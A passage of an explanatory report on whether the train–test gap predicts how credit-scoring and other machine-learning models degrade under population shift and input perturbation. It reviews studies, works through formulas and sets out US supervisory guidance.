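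They think earlier studies missed this inverse relation because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the versions trained for 10 passes and plotted all 10 networks together, the relation disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band. A study that keeps only the models with the best test accuracy will also miss any model that is slightly less accurate on the test set but performs better on other data.

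This shows that the inverse relation exists, but not that it is common. Teney and colleagues say its frequency is hard to estimate, and the ordinary versions of their tissue models differed only slightly in test accuracy. Other researchers' models for the same tissue data beat all of Teney and colleagues' models at both the old and the new hospitals, so the task doesn't require trading accuracy at one for accuracy at the other.

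Their explanation is that the models learned spurious correlations. They prove for a simple linear model that adding a spurious input can reduce the error on the original population and increase it on the new one. Such a model has fitted a real pattern in the original population, so its ordinary test accuracy improves and the train–test gap need not grow, although they describe the model as overfitting to the original data.

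A good average can hide the same problem. Suppose model A is right for 80% of one group of patients and 90% of another, while model B is right for 84% and 70%. If the first group makes up 60% of patients, model A is more accurate overall, by 84% to 78%, but less accurate for the first group, which is the majority. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for groups where models with higher accuracy on the original test data tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data. Some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted data. According to MIT's article on the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.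 Such a search will always find some small groups by chance, so the size of the groups matters more than their existence.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight line is an artefact of the test data, because most popular datasets don't include the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test for. It recommends using data from before and after natural upheavals such as a pandemic. If this is right, the high $R^2$ values above describe mild shifts, and a lender shouldn't count on them in a recession.

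*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for estimating accuracy on shifted data without knowing the correct answers also fail when strong spurious correlations define the subgroups. When the subgroups were different categories of image, five of the methods worked, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

### When memorised noise reverses the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, come closest to testing whether overfitting itself does harm under shift. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. In the training data, they made the region of the world a misleading clue to the object, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The relation between accuracy on the original and shifted populations depended on what the networks had memorised:

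| Training labels | Training accuracy | Relation between test and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | Positive |
| Noisy | 100% | Negative |
| Noisy | Below 100% | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row were smaller, had stronger regularisation or stopped training early. The misleading clue appeared in every row, but the relation reversed only when the networks also memorised the noise.

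This result supports distrusting overfitted models but undermines ranking them by their gaps. All the networks in the middle row had perfect training accuracy, so those with smaller gaps had higher test accuracy, but they did worse on the shifted data. The useful warning sign was the networks' perfect fit to noisy labels. However, half the labels were at risk of corruption, and a carefully tuned credit model doesn't usually come close to fitting its training data perfectly.

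Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem about how this happens. Take a linear model that gives weight to $m$ irrelevant inputs, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Suppose the population changes so that these inputs move against the model's weights by an average of $\gamma$, with random variation of size $\sigma$ around that. If $C$ is the highest score the model gives anyone, and $m\tau\gamma$ is at least $C$, then for anyone with a positive score

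$$P(\text{score turns negative}) \ge 1-\exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

If every weight is 0.1, $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the probability is at least 12% for 25 irrelevant inputs and more than 99.9% for 100. A change in the population, unlike random noise, can shift many inputs the same way for everyone, so its effects add up as they do in an adversarial attack. A model can therefore pass a random perturbation test and still fail when the population changes.

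The theorem depends heavily on the direction in which the inputs change. If that direction is unrelated to the model's weights, most of the effects cancel again. Miller and colleagues assume this in their own theorem, which predicts a straight line with deviations that shrink as the number of inputs grows. Sanyal and colleagues argue that some alignment between the change and the weights is likely in practice. But with many inputs, a slight accidental alignment has little effect, so whether the danger is real depends on why the population changed.

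In one set of simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised accuracy on the original population but lowered it on the shifted one. A larger dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels gives the model more of them to memorise.

### Tabular data and the outcome rate

TableShift, the benchmark that Gardner and colleagues built, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as lending, health and education. They compared 19 methods on it, including XGBoost and several neural networks. In each task, the test population differs from the training population in some definite way. These are the losses in accuracy for the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model (LightGBM is another version of gradient boosting) in four of the tasks:

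| Prediction | What differs | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 points |
| Home-equity loan is repaid | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 points |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 points |
| Adult is unemployed | Education level | 1.3 points |

Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant change, so these losses don't show what a typical lender should expect. They call the loss the "shift gap" and measure it between two groups of people who weren't in the model's training data. It differs from the train–test gap, since a model that has memorised its training data could have no shift gap.

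Across all tasks and methods, ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Part of this must come from some tasks being easier than others. If nearly any model can predict unemployment for both populations, and hardly any can predict hospital readmission for either, the correlation will be high even if luck determines which model for a given task does better on the shifted population. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for choosing between two models that predict default than Miller and colleagues' lines, which compare models on a single task.

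The change in the outcome rate correlated with the size of the shift gap at about 0.7. That change and ordinary accuracy together explained more than 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Changes in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcome, had no clear connection with the shift gap.

The outcome rate matters so much partly because accuracy depends on the share of borrowers who default. Suppose a model flags 40% of defaulters and passes 95% of those who repay. If 20% of applicants default, its accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 84\%$. If 50% default, its accuracy falls to 67.5%, although it treats both groups as before. Its AUC would stay the same if the distribution of scores within each group hadn't changed. A lender should therefore check AUC as well as accuracy before blaming overfitting for a fall in accuracy.

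Methods designed to cope with shift did reduce the shift gap, but mainly by making predictions worse on the original population. No method consistently beat ordinary gradient boosting on the shifted one. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) describes the same thing on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts that includes the satellite, wildlife and tissue images. The specialised methods lost less accuracy than standard training but still usually ended up with lower accuracy on the new population. (It calls the loss a "generalization gap", a name that other researchers use for the train–test gap.)

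Gardner and colleagues compared models by their scores on unseen data and left out training accuracy, so their results don't show whether the train–test gap would have helped predict the losses.

### Credit models over time

Some practitioners believe it does. In *Machine learning model stability*, Sime (2026) draws on the experience of Jaywing, a consultancy that builds credit models. He writes that the models with the best test scores often perform much better on the data used to build them than on the validation data, and that models with a narrower gap usually hold their performance better over time. He advises lenders to accept slightly lower test performance in exchange for a narrower gap.

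The advice could make sense. Suppose one version of a model starts with a Gini of 0.560 and loses 0.010 a year, while a more cautious version starts at 0.555 and loses 0.007 a year. (Gini equals twice the AUC minus 1.) The cautious version would overtake the other after about 20 months, well within the life of many credit models.

These figures are invented, and Sime gives no measured figures for the link between gap and decay. He refers to a pattern in Jaywing's data without stating how many models it covers, how large their gaps were or how quickly each model's performance declined. Jaywing also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells software that helps developers spot overfitting. The claim may still be true, but a lender can't use the article to work out how much test performance to give up for a narrower gap.

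Sime suggests that this happens because heavily overfitted models can capture noise specific to the period when they were built. But if the validation data come from the same period, such patterns don't widen the gap, just as the broker's screening didn't. The gap would predict decay only if models that fit individual borrowers too closely also tend to fit their period too closely. This is plausible, since both require a flexible model, but someone would have to measure whether it holds. Sime recommends choosing between models on data from a later period, which would detect period-specific patterns directly.

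His other main finding, however, is that gradient boosting and neural networks stayed ahead of traditional linear models over a five-year window, and their lead grew. He says such models typically start with a Gini 5–10% higher, which would raise an AUC of 0.76 to between 0.773 and 0.786. In the Taiwanese study, the same types of model had larger gaps than logistic regression. If Jaywing's did too, they lasted better despite their larger gaps, but Sime doesn't report the gaps.

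Ma's *Comparative Analysis of Generalization for Machine Learning Application in Loan Default* seems at first to offer stronger evidence against overfitted models. Ma used a clustering algorithm to sort 255,347 loans into two groups, each of similar borrowers, then trained six models on Group A and tested them on Group B. The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted) with recall (the share of defaulters the model flagged).

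| Model | F1, Group A | F1, Group B | Precision, Group B | Recall, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.129 |
| Decision tree | 0.940 | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.233 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.849 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.450 |
| Support vector machine | 0.702 | 0.302 | 0.195 | 0.671 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.687 | 0.323 | 0.213 | 0.667 |
| Logistic regression | 0.684 | 0.317 | 0.205 | 0.694 |

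The order in Group B almost exactly reverses the order in Group A. However, Ma added artificial defaulters to Group A to balance the two outcomes, but not to Group B. Precision falls when defaults are rarer, even if a model classifies each borrower the same way. Logistic regression flagged about the same share of defaulters in both groups. If about 11% of Group B defaulted, the lower default rate alone would roughly account for the model's lower precision there.

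The random forest's low F1 is also misleading. The forest flagged few borrowers, but those were more than twice as likely to default as the borrowers flagged by any other model. With a default rate of 11% and scores that follow bell curves of equal width, the table implies a Group B AUC of about 0.74 for the forest and 0.75 for logistic regression. The forest may therefore have ranked the new borrowers about as well as logistic regression, and a lower cut-off would have raised its recall.

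The single tree and the nearest-neighbour model did worse, with implied AUCs of about 0.6. Both memorise their training data easily, so this fits the expectation that overfitting hurts performance on a new population. But they might have done just as badly on new borrowers from Group A. We can't rule this out from the Group A scores, because the single tree's recall of 0.999 suggests that training records, or artificial defaulters very similar to them, inflated those scores.

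### Language models

Outsiders usually can't calculate a train–test gap for a large language model, because developers seldom release the training text or the model's scores on it. Published test questions may also be part of that text. The nearest substitute is to write new questions that closely match the published ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 published questions correctly and 82% of 1,000 new ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 1.5 points. The model may have memorised some published answers, but the new questions may also be harder, even with careful matching.

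Image researchers faced the same problem when they collected new versions of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the original images did worse on the new ones, although people did about equally well on both. Miller and colleagues then tested networks trained only on ImageNet. Their accuracy fell less, but it still fell slightly, so part of the original drop came from the new images being harder for the networks.

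People who test language models can use the same control by including a model whose training ended before anyone published the original questions. If that model scores 5 points lower on the new questions and another model scores 8 points lower, memorisation can explain only about 3 of the 8 points.

Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can't show how it will cope with a different kind of text. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies, trained with different random seeds, scored similarly on ordinary test questions but very differently on questions designed to expose shortcuts. They had learned from the same examples in the same way, so their train–test gaps were probably similar too and wouldn't have revealed which copies relied on the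 shortcuts.

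## How should a reviewer test a model that has a large gap?

A reviewer should first check what produced the gap, then compare the model's test performance with that of the alternatives, and only then perturb its inputs. This order puts the easier checks first. If a model with a large gap also predicts worse than an alternative, as the depth-5 XGBoost model did on the simulated borrowers, the bank can reject it without testing whether it is fragile.

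### Checking the gap and the test score

For a random forest, the reviewer should compare the test score with both the training score and the out-of-bag score. The out-of-bag prediction for a training borrower averages only the roughly 37% of trees whose resamples did not include that borrower.

Suppose a random forest that scores borrowers has a training AUC of 1.00 and a test AUC of 0.75. If its out-of-bag AUC is also about 0.75, the gap exists only because, when the training AUC was computed, most of the trees were scoring borrowers they had trained on. If its out-of-bag AUC is 0.80, the 0.05 drop from out-of-bag to test AUC needs another explanation. Perhaps the test borrowers applied in a later year, or some people may appear several times in the training data, so trees that missed one copy of a record trained on another.

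Other kinds of model can also have misleading gaps. If developers add artificial defaulters to the training data, they should calculate the training score on the original records only. If a neural network uses dropout, they should switch it off before calculating either score. Software often reports a training loss calculated while dropout is removing some units, which makes the network look worse on its training data and the gap look smaller.

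To compare two models' test scores, the reviewer can draw a random resample of the test borrowers, score both models on it, record the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the differences shows how much of one model's lead could be luck. In the Taiwanese study, chance typically shifts a single test AUC by about 0.008. If two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across resamples, chance typically shifts the difference between them by only

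$$0.008\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} = 0.005$$

XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.033, which is more than six times this figure, and leads the neural network by 0.013, which is about two and a half times. If each model had been tested on a different set of customers, the typical error would have been 0.011, and the lead over the neural network could easily have been luck.

### Perturbing the inputs

If the model with the large gap predicts better, or if the two models' performance is too close to separate, the reviewer should run a perturbation test. Budgets of 1%, 2% and 5% would be a sensible start, because large budgets mostly measure proper responses to changed inputs. If the bank knows the usual size of its recording errors, it should test that size too. Both models should receive the same altered records. The reviewer should test numeric variables and categories separately, because the Taiwanese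 models ranked differently on the two.

The reviewer should then report volatility, drop and level side by side. For the two models in the first section's invented example, the results might be:

| | Traditional model | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, clean data | 0.760 | 0.790 |
| AUC, perturbed data | 0.757 | 0.775 |
| Perturbation drop | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| ArPPV | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Lending decisions that change | 1% | 3% |

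The machine-learning model ranks noisy applications better, but a recording error is three times as likely to change its decision about an applicant. A bank might reasonably choose either model, depending on how common such errors are and how easily applicants can get them corrected. If the bank prefers the machine-learning model, it should find out where the instability comes from.

### Finding the source of the instability

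Prakash R and colleagues added a little noise to the numeric variables in three models of Taiwanese credit-card default, and XGBoost was the most volatile. They used a 2% noise budget to identify the 10% of test customers whose XGBoost predictions were most volatile, about 600 people.

They compared these customers with the other 5,400 on each variable, using the population stability index (PSI). Lenders normally use this index to check whether their applicants have changed over time. If a share $a_q$ of the volatile customers and a share $b_q$ of the rest fall in band $q$ of a variable, then

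$$\text{PSI}=\sum_q (a_q-b_q)\ln\frac{a_q}{b_q}$$

The index is zero if the two groups have the same distribution, and each band where their shares differ adds to it. In the earliest month, 88% of the volatile customers had a repayment status of 0, compared with 51% of the others. This band adds $(0.88-0.51)\ln(0.88/0.51)=0.20$ to the index.

A reviewer should merge rare values before calculating the index, because a single customer can make it infinite. One of the 5,400 customers had a repayment status of 5 that month and none of the 600 did, which made the index for that variable infinite. Without that customer's band, it would have been 0.85.

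Under raw noise, the index was 1.51 for the latest monthly bill (BILL_AMT1 in the dataset). It was also between 1.00 and 1.31 for the other five bills, because customers with a high bill in one month tend to have one in the next. It was only 0.21 for the credit limit and 0.03 for age. So a reviewer could use the index to pick out the bills as a group, but not to tell which of them mattered.

The index measures only how the volatile customers differ from the rest, so it is also a poor guide to which model is more volatile. For logistic regression, BILL_AMT1 had an even higher index, 2.01, although that model's predictions moved less overall.

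Prakash R and colleagues next fitted a decision tree to predict each customer's volatility from the input variables. The tree splits where volatility differs most, so it can pick out combinations such as a low bill with a small payment. Together, the tree and the index identified BILL_AMT1 as the main source of volatility under raw noise. Under adaptive noise, the main source was PAY_0, the latest repayment status, followed by another bill amount. The trees also split on some payment amounts.

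Finally, Prakash R and colleagues perturbed one variable at a time in all three models. This separates the effects of variables that usually move together and shows where one model is more volatile than the others. XGBoost was more volatile than the other models on BILL_AMT1 under both types of noise. It was also more volatile on the payment amounts, which it relied on more than they did. The researchers therefore looked more closely at BILL_AMT1 and at PAY_AMT2, the payment made a month before the latest one.

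A model could pass every test that changes one input at a time and still fail the joint test, because a problem may appear only when two inputs change together. The single-input tests are useful for explaining the joint test's result.

### Telling a threshold from jaggedness

A volatile region may contain a real threshold, such as a payment size below which customers are much more likely to default. To look for such a threshold, Prakash R and colleagues used the two checks from the third section. The first is a partial-dependence plot. They drew it by giving every customer the same value of a variable, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other values.

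The second counts monotonicity violations, which are reversals in the direction of a customer's predicted risk as one input rises slightly. Suppose four copies of a record differ only in the bill, which increases steadily from one copy to the next. If the predictions are 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.35, they step up once and never reverse, which suggests a threshold. Predictions of 0.20, 0.35, 0.21 and 0.34 reverse twice, which suggests jaggedness. Prakash R and colleagues expect a robust model to have no more than one violation in such a small neighbourhood.

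On BILL_AMT1, XGBoost had a more jagged plot than the other models and a number of violations. The neural network learned a similar overall pattern more smoothly, with few or no violations, which suggests that XGBoost's extra fluctuations were mostly unnecessary. Most customers had low bills, and XGBoost was more volatile there even under adaptive noise, which makes smaller changes where many customers have similar bills.

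On PAY_AMT2, XGBoost's plot had a sharp step. Under raw noise, the most volatile customers also had many violations, so Prakash R and colleagues attribute the volatility to a mixture of proper sensitivity and instability. Under adaptive noise, most of the violations disappeared. The neural network also had some violations, but its predictions moved so little that the violations didn't matter. A reviewer should therefore consider both the number and size of violations.

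The plot can mislead because it shows an average. If a larger bill raises the predicted risk by ten percentage points for half the customers and lowers it by ten points for the rest, the plot is flat. The violation count avoids this problem because it is computed one customer at a time.

A clean step could still be fitted noise, so the reviewer also needs to compare the default rates of new borrowers just below and just above it. Suppose the model predicts 20% on one side and 35% on the other, and there are 200 borrowers on each side. Chance typically shifts the difference between the two default rates by 4.4 points, so the reviewer can probably tell whether a 15-point step is real. For a step from 20% to 23%, they would need about 2,900 borrowers on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small steps are hard to check one by one, even though many of them together can make a model volatile.

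Prakash R and colleagues suggest that monotonicity constraints might make the XGBoost model more robust, but they didn't test them. Such a constraint could prevent the predicted risk from rising when a customer pays more, which seems reasonable for PAY_AMT2. Constraining the effect of bills is less obviously right, because customers with moderate bills may really be the safest.

They also say that the volatile variables may explain XGBoost's larger gap. Their paper recommends investigating this by dividing the training and test data into groups and comparing the gap in each. A much larger gap among customers with low bills, where the predictions were jagged, would support their explanation. They don't report this comparison for the Taiwanese data.

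### Reducing the gap

A developer can also refit the model with stronger limits on overfitting. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this on XGBoost models of home loans and personal loans. For each dataset, they took the best model from their main search and a badly overfitted one. They then tuned two more settings. "Minimum child weight" stops a tree from creating very small groups, and column sampling gives each tree only a random share of the variables.

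| Model | Validation log-loss, before | After | Log-loss gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans, best | 0.0466 | 0.0465 | 0.0065 | 0.0060 |
| Home loans, overfitted | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Personal loans, best | 0.1348 | 0.1345 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Personal loans, overfitted | 0.149 | 0.137 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The overfitted personal-loan model improved most. Its log-loss gap fell by more than three-quarters, and its predictions for new borrowers got better. About 3% of these borrowers defaulted. Unless the exact rate was above 3.4%, giving everyone the same probability of default would have led to a lower log-loss than the original model's.

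The new settings restricted the model severely. Each tree could use only about seven of the 143 variables (5%). The minimum child weight, which is the total weight required in each group after a split, rose from 1 to 188. For yes-or-no outcomes, XGBoost gives a borrower with a predicted risk of $p$ a weight of $p(1-p)$, so a group with a predicted risk of 3% would need about 6,500 of the 35,583 training borrowers.

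Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't perturb the inputs of either version, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller gap made the model more stable. The refitted model may be more stable, since its larger groups leave fewer points where a small change in income or debt can alter the prediction. But it may also have learned real patterns that the noisy model missed, and it could lose some of that advantage when its inputs are wrong. A developer should repeat the perturbation test after any such change to the model.

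The change was still worth making because it improved predictions for new borrowers, but the refitted model did slightly worse than the best one from the main search, which had a log-loss of 0.1348 before extra tuning. Choosing better settings at the start would have been more effective than repairing the overfitted model.

### What American supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors set no limit on the train–test gap, and their April 2026 guidance, described in the first section, mentions neither the gap nor sensitivity tests. It suggests testing models on new data, comparing alternative methods and checking data quality. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers models such as XGBoost but excludes generative AI and AI agents.

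The previous guidance was more specific. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks to check, where appropriate, how "small changes in inputs" affect a model's output. They warned that unexpectedly large effects can indicate instability, and suggested changing several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions. If a model proved unstable, a bank could modify it, rely on it less, restrict its use or develop a new approach.

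The agencies also described performance on the training data and on held-out data as important parts of model development, but they didn't ask banks to calculate the difference. So even under the old guidance, a validator checking whether a model was unstable had official support for a perturbation test but not for using the gap instead.

Banks can still run perturbation tests. The 2026 guidance isn't enforceable, but supervisors can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Appendix D* covers sensitivity analysis, but it belongs to separate guidance on how the largest firms plan their capital.

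Examiners may ask for more than the guidance mentions. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that examiners now ask banks to map out their use of AI in areas such as lending, and that the agencies rely on existing frameworks to do so, including model risk management. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that in November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents. The framework imposes no new requirements on banks and addresses different systems from the credit models discussed here.

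### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether the gap predicts fragility by perturbing many models of each type. Bhattacharyya and colleagues perturbed only two. Researchers would need at least a few dozen models per algorithm on each of several datasets, and would measure every model's gap, volatility and perturbation drop.

The models should have similar test performance. Otherwise, a correlation between gap and drop might only show that weak models have both a large gap and a large drop. Among models with the same test score, a larger gap means a better training score, so the study would show whether models that fit the training data more closely are also less robust.

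If matching would leave too few models, the researchers could use a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that test performance can account for. Let $r_{gd}$ be the correlation between gap and drop, $r_{gt}$ between gap and test loss, and $r_{dt}$ between drop and test loss. Then

$$r_{gd\cdot t}=\frac{r_{gd}-r_{gt}\,r_{dt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gt}^2)(1-r_{dt}^2)}}$$

Even if the gap and the drop have a correlation of 0.5, the gap may add little to what a reviewer can predict from test loss. If test loss has a correlation of 0.7 with the gap and 0.6 with the drop, the partial correlation between the gap and the drop, controlling for test loss, is only 0.14.

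The study wouldn't need thousands of models to detect a strong link. The number required for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

By this calculation, a reviewer needs about 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5, 85 for 0.3 and 194 for 0.2. To control for test loss with a partial correlation, the reviewer needs one more model in each case.

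These figures assume that the models are independent. Thirty XGBoost models with slightly different settings and the same training data are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than thirty independent models would. Training each model on a different random sample of borrowers would help. But even thirty independent models of Taiwanese customers would provide little evidence about British mortgages, so the study needs several datasets.

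The researchers should also measure the gap and the drop on separate halves of the test data, because both calculations use the clean test score. If a model does well on one test sample by luck, its gap looks too small, and its drop may look too large if noise removes that advantage. Using the same sample for both could therefore make a real correlation look weaker.

They should calculate the correlation within each algorithm, because pooling algorithms can create a link or conceal one. In these two invented studies, each algorithm has three models:

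| Study | Algorithm | AUC gaps | AUC drops | Correlation within algorithm | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logistic regression | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 0.003, 0.006, 0.003 | 0 | 0.88 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.030, 0.040, 0.050 | 0.012, 0.015, 0.012 | 0 | |
| B | Gradient boosting | 0.020, 0.040, 0.060 | 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 | 1 | −0.36 |
| | Random forest | 0.200, 0.220, 0.240 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 1 | |

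In study A, the gap doesn't help choose between two boosting models. The pooled correlation is high only because boosting models have larger gaps and larger drops than logistic regression models. In study B, a larger gap always goes with a larger drop among models of the same type, but the pooled correlation is negative because the forests have large gaps and small drops. To avoid being misled by the pooled correlation, researchers can calculate a correlation for each algorithm on each dataset and average the results.

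A strong correlation between the gap and fragility within each algorithm would justify using the gap as a quick screen. It wouldn't prove that overfitting causes fragility, because a setting such as regularisation can affect both. To test whether it does, researchers could keep the settings fixed, flip a growing share of the training labels, and see whether the models' predictions for new borrowers become more volatile.
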